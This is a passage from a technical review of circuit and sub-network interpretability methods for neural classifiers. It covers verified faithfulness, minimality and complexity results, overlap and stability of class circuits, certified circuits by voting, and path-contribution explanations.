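| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 of 72 | 19.2 of 72 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 of 34 | 15.8 of 34 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 of 48 | 29.6 of 48 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 of 8 | 6.8 of 8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

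The proved sub-networks matched the model in every case, as their proofs guarantee, and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since for one traffic sign a sampled sub-network with 35 filters failed to match the model while a proved one with 26 filters did match it.

The sampled search keeps removing parts as long as the difference on the images stays within δ, so the difference tends to end up close to δ. A tiny change in the input can then push it over the limit. If δ is 5, a rise from 4.9 to 5.1 counts as a failure just as a rise to 50 does, so the low percentages don't mean that most sampled sub-networks collapse after a tiny change. Narrow failures probably explain much of the GTSRB result. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, yet nearly three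 quarters of the sub-networks failed. A sampled search with a stricter tolerance than the final check might do much better with almost no extra computation, and would be a fairer comparison.

A sub-network that is clearly within the tolerance stays within it for a small enough input change, because its output and the full model's both change continuously with the input. Hadad and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that even infinitesimal changes break sampled sub-networks. When they reduced ε to 0.007 on CIFAR-10, the share of sub-networks that stayed within the tolerance rose to 73.7%.

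Sub-networks have more difficulty matching the model across larger input regions. At ε = 0.05 on MNIST, none of the sampled sub-networks matched it throughout the region. The proved ones did, but they kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons (85%), so they explain little.

A bound on the correct class's logit still allows another logit to overtake it, so the sub-network may predict a different class from the model. Hadad and colleagues also tested a condition closer to preserving the prediction, which required the correct class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up. On MNIST, 73.0% of the sampled sub-networks met this condition throughout the region. The proved sub-networks had 12.0 neurons, compared with 5.2 for the sampled ones, so a proved sub-network isn't always similar in size to a sampled one.

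All these proofs concern a fixed sub-network. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that the selected parts stay the same when a few example images change. The next section covers that result.

### Every value the rest of the network can take

Input-robustness still depends on the values that replace the parts of the model outside the sub-network. For their second guarantee, Hadad and colleagues keep the image fixed and vary those values. A sub-network is patching-robust if its logit on the image stays within δ of the full model's, whichever input in Z the replacement activations come from.

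The joined network now has two inputs. The full model takes an input z from the region, and the copy of the sub-network takes the original image along with the full model's activations from outside the sub-network. The verifier then compares the copy's logit with the full model's logit on the original image.

Hadad and colleagues compared the proved sub-networks with ones they had found using zeros or average activations:

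| Images | ε | δ | Held, found with zeros | Held, found with averages | Parts kept (zeros, averages, proved) | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 of 72 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 of 34 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 of 48 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 of 8 | 176 s |

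The percentages leave out cases where the verifier timed out while checking a sub-network found with zeros or averages. On CIFAR-10, these were 31% of the total. Including them would put the 46.4% for zeros somewhere between 32%, if all of them had failed, and 63%, if all had passed.

Over a small region, matching the model under every patching value can be much easier than matching it with everything set to zero, even though there are infinitely many patching values. The values all come from inputs close to the image, so they still carry nearly everything the model computed from it. In the small network with ε = 0.1, replacing all four hidden neurons with their values on any other input in the region keeps the logit A between 1.8 and 2.2. With a tolerance of 0.5, a sub-network with no hidden neurons would therefore pass.

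In a later experiment that combined both guarantees, the search once removed every component, and Hadad and colleagues excluded the resulting empty circuit. The MNIST results are consistent with this. When the team halved the patching radius to 0.005, the proved sub-networks shrank from 17.0 to 11.3 neurons, and about nine in ten of the other sub-networks passed.

Patching-robustness therefore limits how much small changes in the rest of the network can disturb the output, but it doesn't test whether the sub-network could produce the output without information from the rest. Bayat Makou and colleagues note a related problem in language models, where patching with values from another input gives only an upper bound on how well a circuit performs alone.

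### Scores that change with the test

For most networks, researchers cannot prove that a sub-network matches the model, so they rely on measured scores. Miller and colleagues found that these scores depend heavily on seemingly minor details of the test. They re-examined a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. Its score is how much of the model's logit difference between the two names it reproduces, as a percentage.

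The original test patched whole components with averages, except at the word positions where the circuit uses them, and gave a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues patched connections instead, the scores rose substantially, with a median well above 100%. Patching at all word positions lowered the scores. The version with connections and particular positions most closely matches the circuit that the earlier researchers described, so it is awkward that it overshoots the model.

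The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. Averaging the percentages also gave the higher score on the real circuit.

An average can also be good despite large errors in both directions. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) therefore looks for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's, and reports that this circuit fails on a significant fraction of the prompts for its own task. This kind of search can find failures in networks too large for a verifier, but it can't prove that there are none.

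Miller and colleagues also re-examined the tiny transformers on which ACDC had done poorly when it used values from other inputs. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each word. The connection is necessary if its value is replaced with zero, which destroys that information, but not if the value comes from another input, where the positions are the same. The experiment's answer key was based on replacing values with zeros. With a key that matched the replacement in use, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a task depends on both the measure and the replacement.

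Later work on language models only partly supports this. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), patching with values from other inputs made good scores much easier to reach but gave less satisfying circuits, while patching with averages gave more complete circuits. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the dependence by comparing the effects of the same attention heads under removal and under patching in two directions.

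Some results hold when the replacement values change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which take over when other heads are missing, in the same name-completion task. Its ranking reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97 whether the replacements were zeros, averages, values from other inputs or random noise. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time reached only 0.60 to 0.75. Here the method mattered more than the replacement, although the evidence comes from one task in one model.

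### Four meanings of "minimal"

A useful sub-network must also be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with the exclusive-or model from the first section. In that model, component 1 alone matches the output, components 2 and 3 are identical, as are 4 and 5, and component 6 is always 0.

| Kind | Condition on a faithful sub-network | Example |
|---|---|---|
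| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the match | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | one, two, three |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | two, four |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful sub-network has fewer components | one |

(The paper's own example of the first kind is components one to five. But removing any single one of those breaks the match, so that set is also locally minimal. All six components separate the two kinds properly, because removing the sixth changes nothing.)

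A verifier could certify either of the last two examples. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that such proofs certify how a circuit behaves but don't identify a unique true circuit.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) introduced quasi-minimality, a weaker goal that a search can reach quickly. The full network matches itself and the empty network does not match it, so if an experimenter removes components in any fixed order, the match must break at some step. A binary search finds such a step with about 7 tests for 72 filters. One greedy pass, which tries removing each filter once, takes 72 tests. Repeating the pass until no more filters can be removed guarantees local minimality but can take up to 2,628 tests.

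Greedy removal always reaches a subset-minimal sub-network if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful sub-network never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final sub-network includes a component c but contains a smaller faithful sub-network without it. When the search tested removing c, every component of that smaller sub-network was still present. By monotonicity, the sub-network would have stayed faithful without c, so the search would have removed it. This argument fails for the exclusive-or model because component one matches the output alone, but adding component two breaks the match.

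Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by requiring both kinds of robustness together, with a patching region that includes the input region. Adding a component to the sub-network then replaces the component's patched value with its value on the actual input. That value was already among the allowed patches, so the earlier proof covers this case.

This step also assumes that values from different inputs can be combined freely. Ordinary networks with several layers don't satisfy this assumption, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next. Another tiny network in the paper has the output v1 − v2 + v3, where v1 and v2 both equal ReLU(x) and v3 equals x. Suppose x = 1, the patching inputs range from 0.8 to 1.2, and the tolerance is 0.1. The neuron v3 is faithful by itself, because v1 and v2 take their values from the same patching input and cancel. With v1 added, the sub-network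 is no longer faithful, because v1 is fixed at 1 while v2 can be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. A greedy search that starts with all three neurons therefore can't remove any of them, even though v3 alone is enough.

In the experiments, as in this example, all outside values come from one input, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting sub-networks are subset-minimal.

To look for the smallest faithful sub-network, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, groups of components whose removal from the full model leaves a sub-network that no longer matches it. If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful sub-network keeps it faithful, then the smallest faithful sub-network is the smallest selection that includes at least one component from every blocking set. For example, if the only blocking sets were {p} and {q, r}, the smallest faithful sub-network would contain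 p and either q or r.

The MNIST experiment used blocking sets of up to three neurons, which means up to 6,579 groups for each image. VGG-16 has roughly 4,000 channels, which would give more than 10 billion groups of three. A partial list of blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of the sub-network. Some greedy searches on MNIST reached that bound, so if monotonicity held, they had found the smallest possible sub-network.

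### Why the proofs cover only small networks

The networks with proved sub-networks have between 8 and 72 parts, while Vi-CD searches about 2,000 connections in a ViT-B. According to Hadad and colleagues, current verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

Choosing the sub-network is also hard, so faster verifiers would not solve the whole problem. Adolfi and colleagues analysed this choice for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. Their basic problem, deciding whether a network contains a sub-network of at most u neurons that gives the same output on one input, is NP-complete. One can check a proposed sub-network by running it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

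If the sub-network has to match the model on all possible inputs, even checking whether a proposed one does is hard, and finding the smallest one is believed to be harder still (it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete). The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and also when a slightly larger sub-network is acceptable. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses.

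Adolfi and colleagues suggest that some circuits look faithful on test data but fail elsewhere partly because matching the model on a few known inputs is a much easier problem than matching it on all inputs. They also argue that ACDC, as a fast method, is unlikely to find minimal circuits but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which may contain many unnecessary components.

These are worst-case results for exact matches. The search may be easier if trained networks have helpful structure or if the output only has to match within a tolerance. Adolfi and colleagues allow for both possibilities, but think the experimental evidence so far is against helpful structure. The greedy searches that reached the lower bound on MNIST are a small piece of evidence for such structure, from a network with 34 neurons. In practice, one can translate the single-input problem into a standard logic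 problem (SAT), for which good solvers exist, but an efficient translation is unlikely for the version with all inputs.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extends proof to a model the size of GPT-2 small by changing the network to make the proof easier. Somani removed LayerNorm, replaced the smooth functions in the attention and MLP blocks with ones that are easier to verify, and replaced selected attention heads with short programs. In the resulting model, a circuit with three connections determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double quotation mark. The proof covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream. It doesn't apply to the original model.

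Somani's small circuits without specially built parts often matched the model almost exactly, but they failed on some prompts outside the data used to extract them. Choosing the right closing bracket requires the same procedure with different symbols, and the circuit that matched the model exactly on this task kept all 144 attention heads.

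## How much sub-networks differ between classes and between runs

The guarantees in the previous section apply to an already extracted sub-network. Running the same method for another class, or on other images of the same class, usually selects a different set of parts. The size of the difference matters for two common assumptions, that each class uses a largely separate part of the network and that a search finds the only circuit for a class.

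### Measuring overlap

Most researchers use Jaccard similarity, which is the number of parts that two sub-networks share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

It is 1 for identical sub-networks and 0 for sub-networks with nothing in common.

In the small network, take the effective paths with θ = 0.5 for the inputs (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), both of which the network assigns to class A. Merged, they contain five connections. The path for (1, 0.3), which the network assigns to class B, contains three: x1 → a1, a1 → b2 and b2 → B. The two classes share only x1 → a1, out of seven connections in total, so the similarity is 1/7. Other choices of unit, layer and threshold give very different answers for the same inputs:

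| Parts compared | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All connections | 1/7 = 0.14 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| All hidden neurons | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| First hidden layer only | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Second hidden layer only | 0/2 = 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

Two sub-networks of the same size with a similarity of 0.5 have two thirds of their parts in common. Two random selections that each keep a fraction s of the network have a similarity of about s/(2 − s), or 0.05 when s is 10%.

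### Overlap between classes

In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu and colleagues compared the class paths of the ten digits in LeNet-5 by their connections. The average similarity between two digits was about 0.5. The digit 1 was least similar to the others, at about 0.35, while 5 and 8 had a similarity of 0.6. Qiu and colleagues attribute these differences to the shapes of the digits. Path size may also matter, because the similarity can't exceed the size of the smaller path divided by that of the larger one. A handwritten 1 covers few pixels, so its path may be small.

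The paper calls this result path specialization and emphasises the half that differs, but the shared half is at least as striking. The merged path of all digits contains 13.8% of the connections, so no single digit's path can contain more than that. Two random selections of that size would have a similarity of only about 0.07.

Sub-networks overlap more when their classes have related meanings. Qiu and colleagues found this for 15 classes of CIFAR-100, where the sub-networks for flowers resembled each other more than they resembled those for vehicles or landscapes. Wang, Hu and Su compared the gates of their 1,000 ImageNet sub-networks and sorted them into 25 clusters. One cluster contained robin, goldfinch and snowbird, and another French loaf, cheeseburger and hot dog. The labels had no direct role in the comparison, so the gates must reflect some of what the classes have in common. Airliner,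 lighthouse and boathouse also ended up together, perhaps because of the sky and water around them, so the common feature need not be the object itself. Wang, Hu and Su give no figure for how clearly the clusters separate.

Żukowska et al. found the same tendency among connections in OpenCLIP. The Vi-CD circuit for the Pembroke corgi shared many more connections with the Cardigan corgi circuit than with the revolver or tench circuits. The revolver circuit was closest to the rifle and assault rifle circuits. A shared setting is less likely to explain these similarities, because Vi-CD removes connections that carry only the background.

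### Are class paths almost exclusive?

These results seem to contradict Yu and colleagues, who in 2018 described the critical paths of different classes as "almost exclusive from each other". They based this on channels in the upper layers of VGG-16, most of which responded mainly to one CIFAR-10 class. They did not report how similar whole sub-networks were.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of layers. Yu and colleagues selected channels only in the last six convolutional layers (52 of 512 in each, or 312 in total), so all classes share the 1,152 channels in the earlier layers. Two classes with no selected channels in common would still have a similarity of 1,152/(1,152 + 624) = 0.65 over all convolutional channels, which is higher than the average between digits in LeNet-5.

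Overlap is also higher in layers where the sub-networks are dense, because two selections that each fill most of a layer must share many of its parts. The effective paths that Qiu and colleagues extracted are densest near the input.

A strict threshold also makes almost any two selections look exclusive, since two random sets of 52 channels out of 512 would share only about five. The sub-networks of Yu and colleagues rejected most images of other classes, which is better evidence of specialisation than low overlap. Strict exclusivity is also impossible beyond a small number of classes. Ten classes with 52 channels each would need 520 channels, and the layer has only 512. With 1,000 classes that each keep 10% of the channels, the average channel belongs to 100 class sub-networks.

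The trend can even depend on whether sub-networks are compared by weights or by connections. In a convolutional network, one weight acts at many positions in the image, and each position counts as a separate connection. Qiu and colleagues followed a ResNet through training and found a phase in which the classes came to share fewer weights while their overlap in connections stayed about the same. They conclude that the network separates classes mainly by using different filters.

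Another of their arguments for specialisation is weaker. They merged the class paths of ResNet-50 one at a time and found that the merged path grew quickly over the first 50 classes and slowly after that. They connect this with the roughly 100 basic categories in ImageNet. But almost any series of overlapping sets produces such a curve, because the more connections the merged path already contains, the fewer a new class can add.

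### Combining the circuits of two classes

If the circuits for two classes perform separate functions, their union should perform both. In the OpenCLIP experiment mentioned earlier, Żukowska et al. formed eight unions of circuits for every pair of the ten Imagenette classes, using only circuits with an accuracy above 80%. They take the unions' success at telling two classes apart as evidence that the model organises its computation into separable mechanisms.

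A second experiment complicates that conclusion. For each pair of classes, they ran the search eight times on different samples, each containing equal numbers of images from the two classes. Most of the connections in the resulting circuits also appeared in circuits for both individual classes, and relatively few belonged to only one. The comparison overstates sharing, because a connection counted as belonging to a class if any run for that class had selected it. Still, if the two classes share most of these connections, their circuits do not consist of separate sets of connections.

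The two results are compatible because two classes can use the same connections with different values passing through them. In the small network, for example, b1 feeds both logits, and its value changes with the image. A high Jaccard similarity therefore does not show that the network processes the classes in the same way.

### Overlap between runs for the same class

For each class, Żukowska et al. ran Vi-CD 20 times, each time on a new random sample of 128 images. Circuits for the same class had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, clearly higher than circuits for different classes. If two circuits are the same size, this means they share 75 to 89% of their connections. About a third of the connections (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. This figure presumably excludes connections that no run selected, because a whole circuit is usually smaller than a third of the network.

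Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable in both ViT-B and OpenCLIP. Circuit stability, measured by similarity, rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 images to 128.

The remaining differences have two main explanations. Żukowska et al. think that the model itself is redundant, so several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Anani and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Vi-CD, think that methods like this one overfit to the chosen images and pick up parts that respond to chance features of those images.

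Redundancy alone can produce different sub-networks from a single image. Suppose a search on the small network, on the input (1, 1), only has to preserve the prediction and sets whatever it removes to zero. It removes b2, which is inactive, and keeps b1. If it then tries removing a1 before a2, it ends with a2 and b1, while the opposite order leaves a1 and b1. Both sub-networks give A = 1 and B = 0.5, and their similarity is 1/3.

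If a search always tests connections in the same order, redundancy can cause differences between runs only when something in the sample changes which of the equivalent routes the search keeps. Redundancy and chance patterns in the sample can therefore both be causes, and the effect of sample size fits either explanation. A larger sample contains fewer chance patterns, but it also gives a more precise estimate of each connection's effect, so the search chooses more consistently between equivalent routes.

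The stability experiments with Vi-CD varied only the images and their number, so they do not settle why circuits differ between runs. Three other experiments could separate the possible explanations better. The first would keep the images fixed and change the order in which the search tests connections, so any difference would have to come from the model and the search. The second would test each circuit on the images from another run, where an overfitted circuit should lose accuracy and an equivalent one should not. The third would remove from the full model the connections unique to each of two circuits, separately and then together. If the circuits are backups for each other, removing either set should do little damage and removing both should do much more.

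### Thousands of sub-networks with the same output

In a very small network, one can test every possible sub-network instead of searching for one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes the exclusive or of two inputs. They ran each sub-network with everything else deleted and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They also tried to describe each of the 85 as a series of logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions.

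The median number of explanations, each a sub-network paired with a description, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. The number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. A classifier with many classes might therefore have fewer explanations per class than these tiny networks suggest, although nobody can count them in a network of normal size.

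The network they tested that was most like a real classifier distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They tested only its last layers, whose 21 connections have about 2.1 million subsets. In these layers, 3,209 sub-networks gave the right output. Each also works when attached to the complete lower layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working sub-networks.

These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms. A sub-network that works often still works with a harmless connection added, and both versions count. The test also compares only final answers, which makes it easier to pass than a comparison of logits. Counting only sub-networks that fail when any part is removed would shorten the lists considerably, but more than one could remain. In the exclusive-or model of Hadad and colleagues, component one and the pair of components two and four both meet this requirement.

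Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it is a problem that two incompatible accounts of a model can have equal support. Any sub-network that lets someone predict or control the model may be good enough for that purpose, but the conflict is a problem for someone who wants to know how the model reaches its output. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest sub-network would solve it, and ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more neuron.

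### Variation from the estimate itself

Non-uniqueness would remain even with unlimited data, but some variation between runs arises because researchers estimate the importance of each connection from a limited number of examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG and related methods on three language models.

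They first computed exact effects by patching single connections in GPT-2 small. Across inputs, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean, so a connection's importance depends on the example. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A circuit is found by averaging such scores across inputs and keeping the connections above a cutoff, so connections near the cutoff can easily move in or out of the circuit.

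Circuits extracted from 100 bootstrapped datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original examples, had an average similarity of 0.561. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The three averages are not strictly comparable because the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks.

Changing the settings of the method had an even larger effect. On the date-range completion task, the circuit found by one variant of EAP-IG had a similarity of 0.086 with the typical circuit. Many of these circuits have fewer than 30 connections, so changing a few connections lowers the similarity considerably. Replacing one connection in a circuit of six lowers it to 5/7, or 0.71.

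This instability is weak evidence for redundancy. In the bootstrap experiment, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs on average, and two circuits that both fail to reproduce the model are not equivalent explanations of it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard write that instability is consistent with non-uniqueness but does not prove it.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average similarity exceeds 0.8 in at least 100 bootstrap samples. The Vi-CD circuits would probably not meet this threshold, but a direct comparison is difficult because Żukowska et al. drew fresh images instead of bootstrapping.

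### Voting on each component

Anani and colleagues respond to the instability with a method called Certified Circuits, which keeps only the parts that an extraction method selects consistently. It works with any method that turns a set of images into a list of selected parts:

1. Take the example images of a class and delete each one at random with probability p.
2. Extract a sub-network from the remaining images.
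3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the result.
4. Mark a component as "in" if it is selected in more than a fraction τ of the runs, as "out" if it is left out in more than a fraction τ, and as undecided otherwise.
5. Keep only the components marked "in".

The method also applies a statistical correction, which gives 99.9% confidence that none of the "in" and "out" decisions is due to chance in the random deletions. The method is fast if the extraction method scores each image separately, because it then computes the scores only once. For one class in ResNet-101, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single ordinary extraction.

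The guarantee covers up to r edits to the set of images, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The formula comes from bounding the fraction of runs that the edits can affect. If someone replaces r images, the random deletion removes all of them with probability p^r, leaving the same images as before. The edits can therefore affect at most a fraction 1 − p^r of the runs. A component that was in more than τ of the runs is still in more than τ − (1 − p^r) of them. This bound is at least one half when p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ, and solving for r gives the formula.

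With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the result is 5.67, so the guarantee covers five edits. After five edits, a component marked "in" is still in more than 54% of the runs. A sixth edit could lower that share to 48%.

A high deletion probability leaves the extraction method with few images. Anani et al. used 50 images per class, so p = 0.9 would leave about five per run. For their main results on images they chose p = 0.6, which leaves about 20 but covers only one edit. With 1,000 images per class they could cover 59 edits, or about 6% of the images. Even this is a much smaller change than drawing a completely new sample, as Żukowska et al. did.

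### Limits of the guarantee

The argument shows only that a majority of the runs stays on the same side. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged, but a second vote could have a different result. Suppose a channel is in every run, and someone replaces one image with an unusual one that pushes the channel out of any run that includes it. With p = 0.6, the new image is in 40% of the runs, so the channel is now in only 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below 0.95, so a new vote would mark the channel as undecided and drop it.

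The guarantee also does not show whether a component causes the decision, because it measures only how consistently the extraction method selects that component. A rule that always chose the first ten channels in every layer would pass the vote perfectly. If every photograph of a crocodile shows water, a method that selects water channels will do so in nearly every run, and the vote will mark them as "in".

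The vote can remove features that appear in only some of the images. For the class "digital watch" in ResNet-101, the channels marked "in" responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided channels responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues describe these as spurious.

The vote could also drop redundant parts. If a search keeps a1 in half of the runs and a2 in the other half, the vote drops both, as would the threshold of Xie and colleagues. The image experiments avoid this problem because they rank channels by score, and two interchangeable channels can both rank highly. A method like Vi-CD, which removes one connection at a time, would be more prone to it.

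### Size and accuracy of certified sub-networks

Anani and colleagues extracted sub-networks for 100 ImageNet classes from ResNet-101, with and without the vote. They tested the sub-networks on ImageNet and four other image sets. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong, OOD-CV shows objects in unusual settings, poses and weather, and the version of ImageNet-C used here contains blurred images. ImageNet-O contains objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. The table gives the highest accuracy at any size and the share of channels kept at that size.

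| Images | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Share kept, ordinary | Share kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70.0% | 33.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40.0% | 34.2% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40.0% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70.0% | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The certified sub-networks are smaller and more accurate in every row. Anani and colleagues conclude that they capture the class better and carry over to new kinds of images. But as with the cat circuit, they test each sub-network only on images labelled with its own class, so a sub-network that always predicted that class would score 100%. The full model recognises 7% of the ImageNet-A images and the certified sub-networks recognise 94%, so the sub-networks do not reproduce the model. They may have lost the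 channels that support competing classes.

The last row makes this explanation more likely. Since the objects in ImageNet-O belong to none of the classes, an "accuracy" of 98% means that each sub-network almost always assigns them to its own class. A test on images of other classes, like the one Yu and colleagues ran, would show how much of the gain in the other rows has the same cause. The ImageNet row uses the same images for extraction and testing.

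The gains also depend on how the channels are scored. The table uses relevance scores. With average activations, the vote raised ImageNet accuracy only from 80% to 82%, and with a rank-based score only from 81% to 82%. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the best accuracy with the vote and the best without it differed by at most about two points on each of the five sets.

The results on GPT-2 small are easier to interpret because the test uses new prompts and counts only the correct next word. To answer every prompt correctly on three language tasks, EAP-IG needed 30%, 20% and 4% of the connections without the vote, and 12.9%, 12.5% and 1% with it. Anani and colleagues chose the best of nine combinations of τ and p for each task, so some of the reduction may come from that choice.

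## What a sub-network explains about a single decision

Someone who asks why a network classified a photograph as a truck may want to know which parts of the photograph mattered, which parts of the network passed their effect on to the output, or why the network scored "truck" above "car". A sub-network that helps answer one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

### Three answers for one input

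In the small network, the answers can even be opposite. At the input (1, 0.4), the network predicts class A, with a logit of 1.8 against 1.5 for the other class. The table gives each path's contribution to the two logits and to their difference, which decides the prediction.

| Path | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → a1 → b1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 → a2 → b1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x1 → a1 → b2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
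| x2 → a2 → b2 | −1.6 | −3.2 | 1.6 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Adding up the paths from each input to logit A gives 3 for x1 and −1.2 for x2, so x1 supports A and x2 opposes it. These sums are correct for A alone, but explaining why A won requires the same sums for the difference A − B, which are −1.5 for x1 and 1.8 for x2. The input x2 lowers A but lowers B by much more, so B would win without it.

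An image sub-network best answers the question about internal parts, because it lists the neurons or connections that contributed on this image. With a gradient or a sum over paths, it can also show which pixels mattered. It can explain why A beat B only if the search used both logits and kept connections like the one from a2 to b2. Vi-CD uses both logits by measuring their difference, whereas most tracing methods start from a single logit.

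A class sub-network describes what usually supports a class. For a given image, it can at most suggest which parts of the model mattered, since some of its parts may be inactive on that image and a part that mattered may be missing. Finding the important pixels requires running the image through the sub-network, and the result describes the sub-network's response, which can differ from the full model's. A class sub-network is therefore a poor guide to why the full model scored "truck" above "car" on one photograph. One could run the sub-networks for both classes and compare their logits, but the comparison is valid only if each logit matches the full model's on that photograph, which few experiments check.

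### Strong paths with a small total

The calculation in the table also works for larger networks, as Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) show in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. They apply integrated gradients to whole paths. They move the input from a baseline to the actual image, and at each point they multiply the gradients along a path, then add up the results. The contributions of all paths sum exactly to the change in the output, even in a network with biases, and the contributions of the paths from one pixel sum to that pixel's integrated gradient. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the method reproduces the numbers in the table.

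A deep network has too many paths to list, so the program searches for the strongest ones by extending partial paths one neuron at a time. For each partial path, it computes an upper limit on the contribution of any complete path that begins with it, and it always extends the partial path with the highest limit next. Once a complete path's contribution is larger than every remaining limit, it must be the strongest path not yet found. This worked on a laptop for a fully connected network with 12 layers of 128 neurons, which has about 10²⁸ paths. However, the sum is exact only over all paths, and a few thousand of the strongest may account for a small part of it.

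A single neuron's score can be small because large positive and negative contributions cancel. In one of their examples, a neuron in the first hidden layer of a network for handwritten digits was strongly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the logit for 3. The neuron reaches that logit through 16,384 paths, whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. These contributions were about as large as those to the logits for 8 and 9, on which the neuron had a large net effect.

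This happens to a mild degree in the small network. At (1, 0.4), b2 contributes only 0.4 to A, compared with 1.4 for b1. But the two paths through b2 contribute 2 and −1.6, each larger in magnitude than any path through b1. A method that ranks neurons by net contribution would drop b2 first, although the decision depends on the balance between b2's two inputs.

### The pathway gradient

Khakzar and colleagues use an image sub-network to map important pixels. Their map, which they call the pathway gradient, is the pixel gradient described earlier, computed with every neuron outside the sub-network fixed at its value on the image.

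They read this gradient as a map because the resulting network is exactly linear near the image. The linear region ends where a neuron's total z reaches zero. While no other neuron has switched, the distance from the image to that point is

|z| / (length of the gradient of z).

The smallest of these distances is the radius within which the network is linear. Every selected neuron has a nonzero contribution, so it is active and its z is above zero. Since the fixed neurons can't switch, the radius must be positive.

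In the small network at (1, 1), the neuron b2 has a total of −1, and the gradient of that total is (1, −2), which has length √5. The full network is therefore linear only within a distance of 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the sub-network consists of a1, a2 and b1, with b2 fixed at 0, this distance grows to 1. The gradient of A is (1, 1) throughout that larger region, but in the full network it changes to (3, −3) as soon as b2 switches on. The pathway gradient is more stable here because it leaves out b2, the neuron through which a larger change takes effect. The full network is also linear in a small region around almost any image, and the proof gives no minimum size for the sub-network's region.

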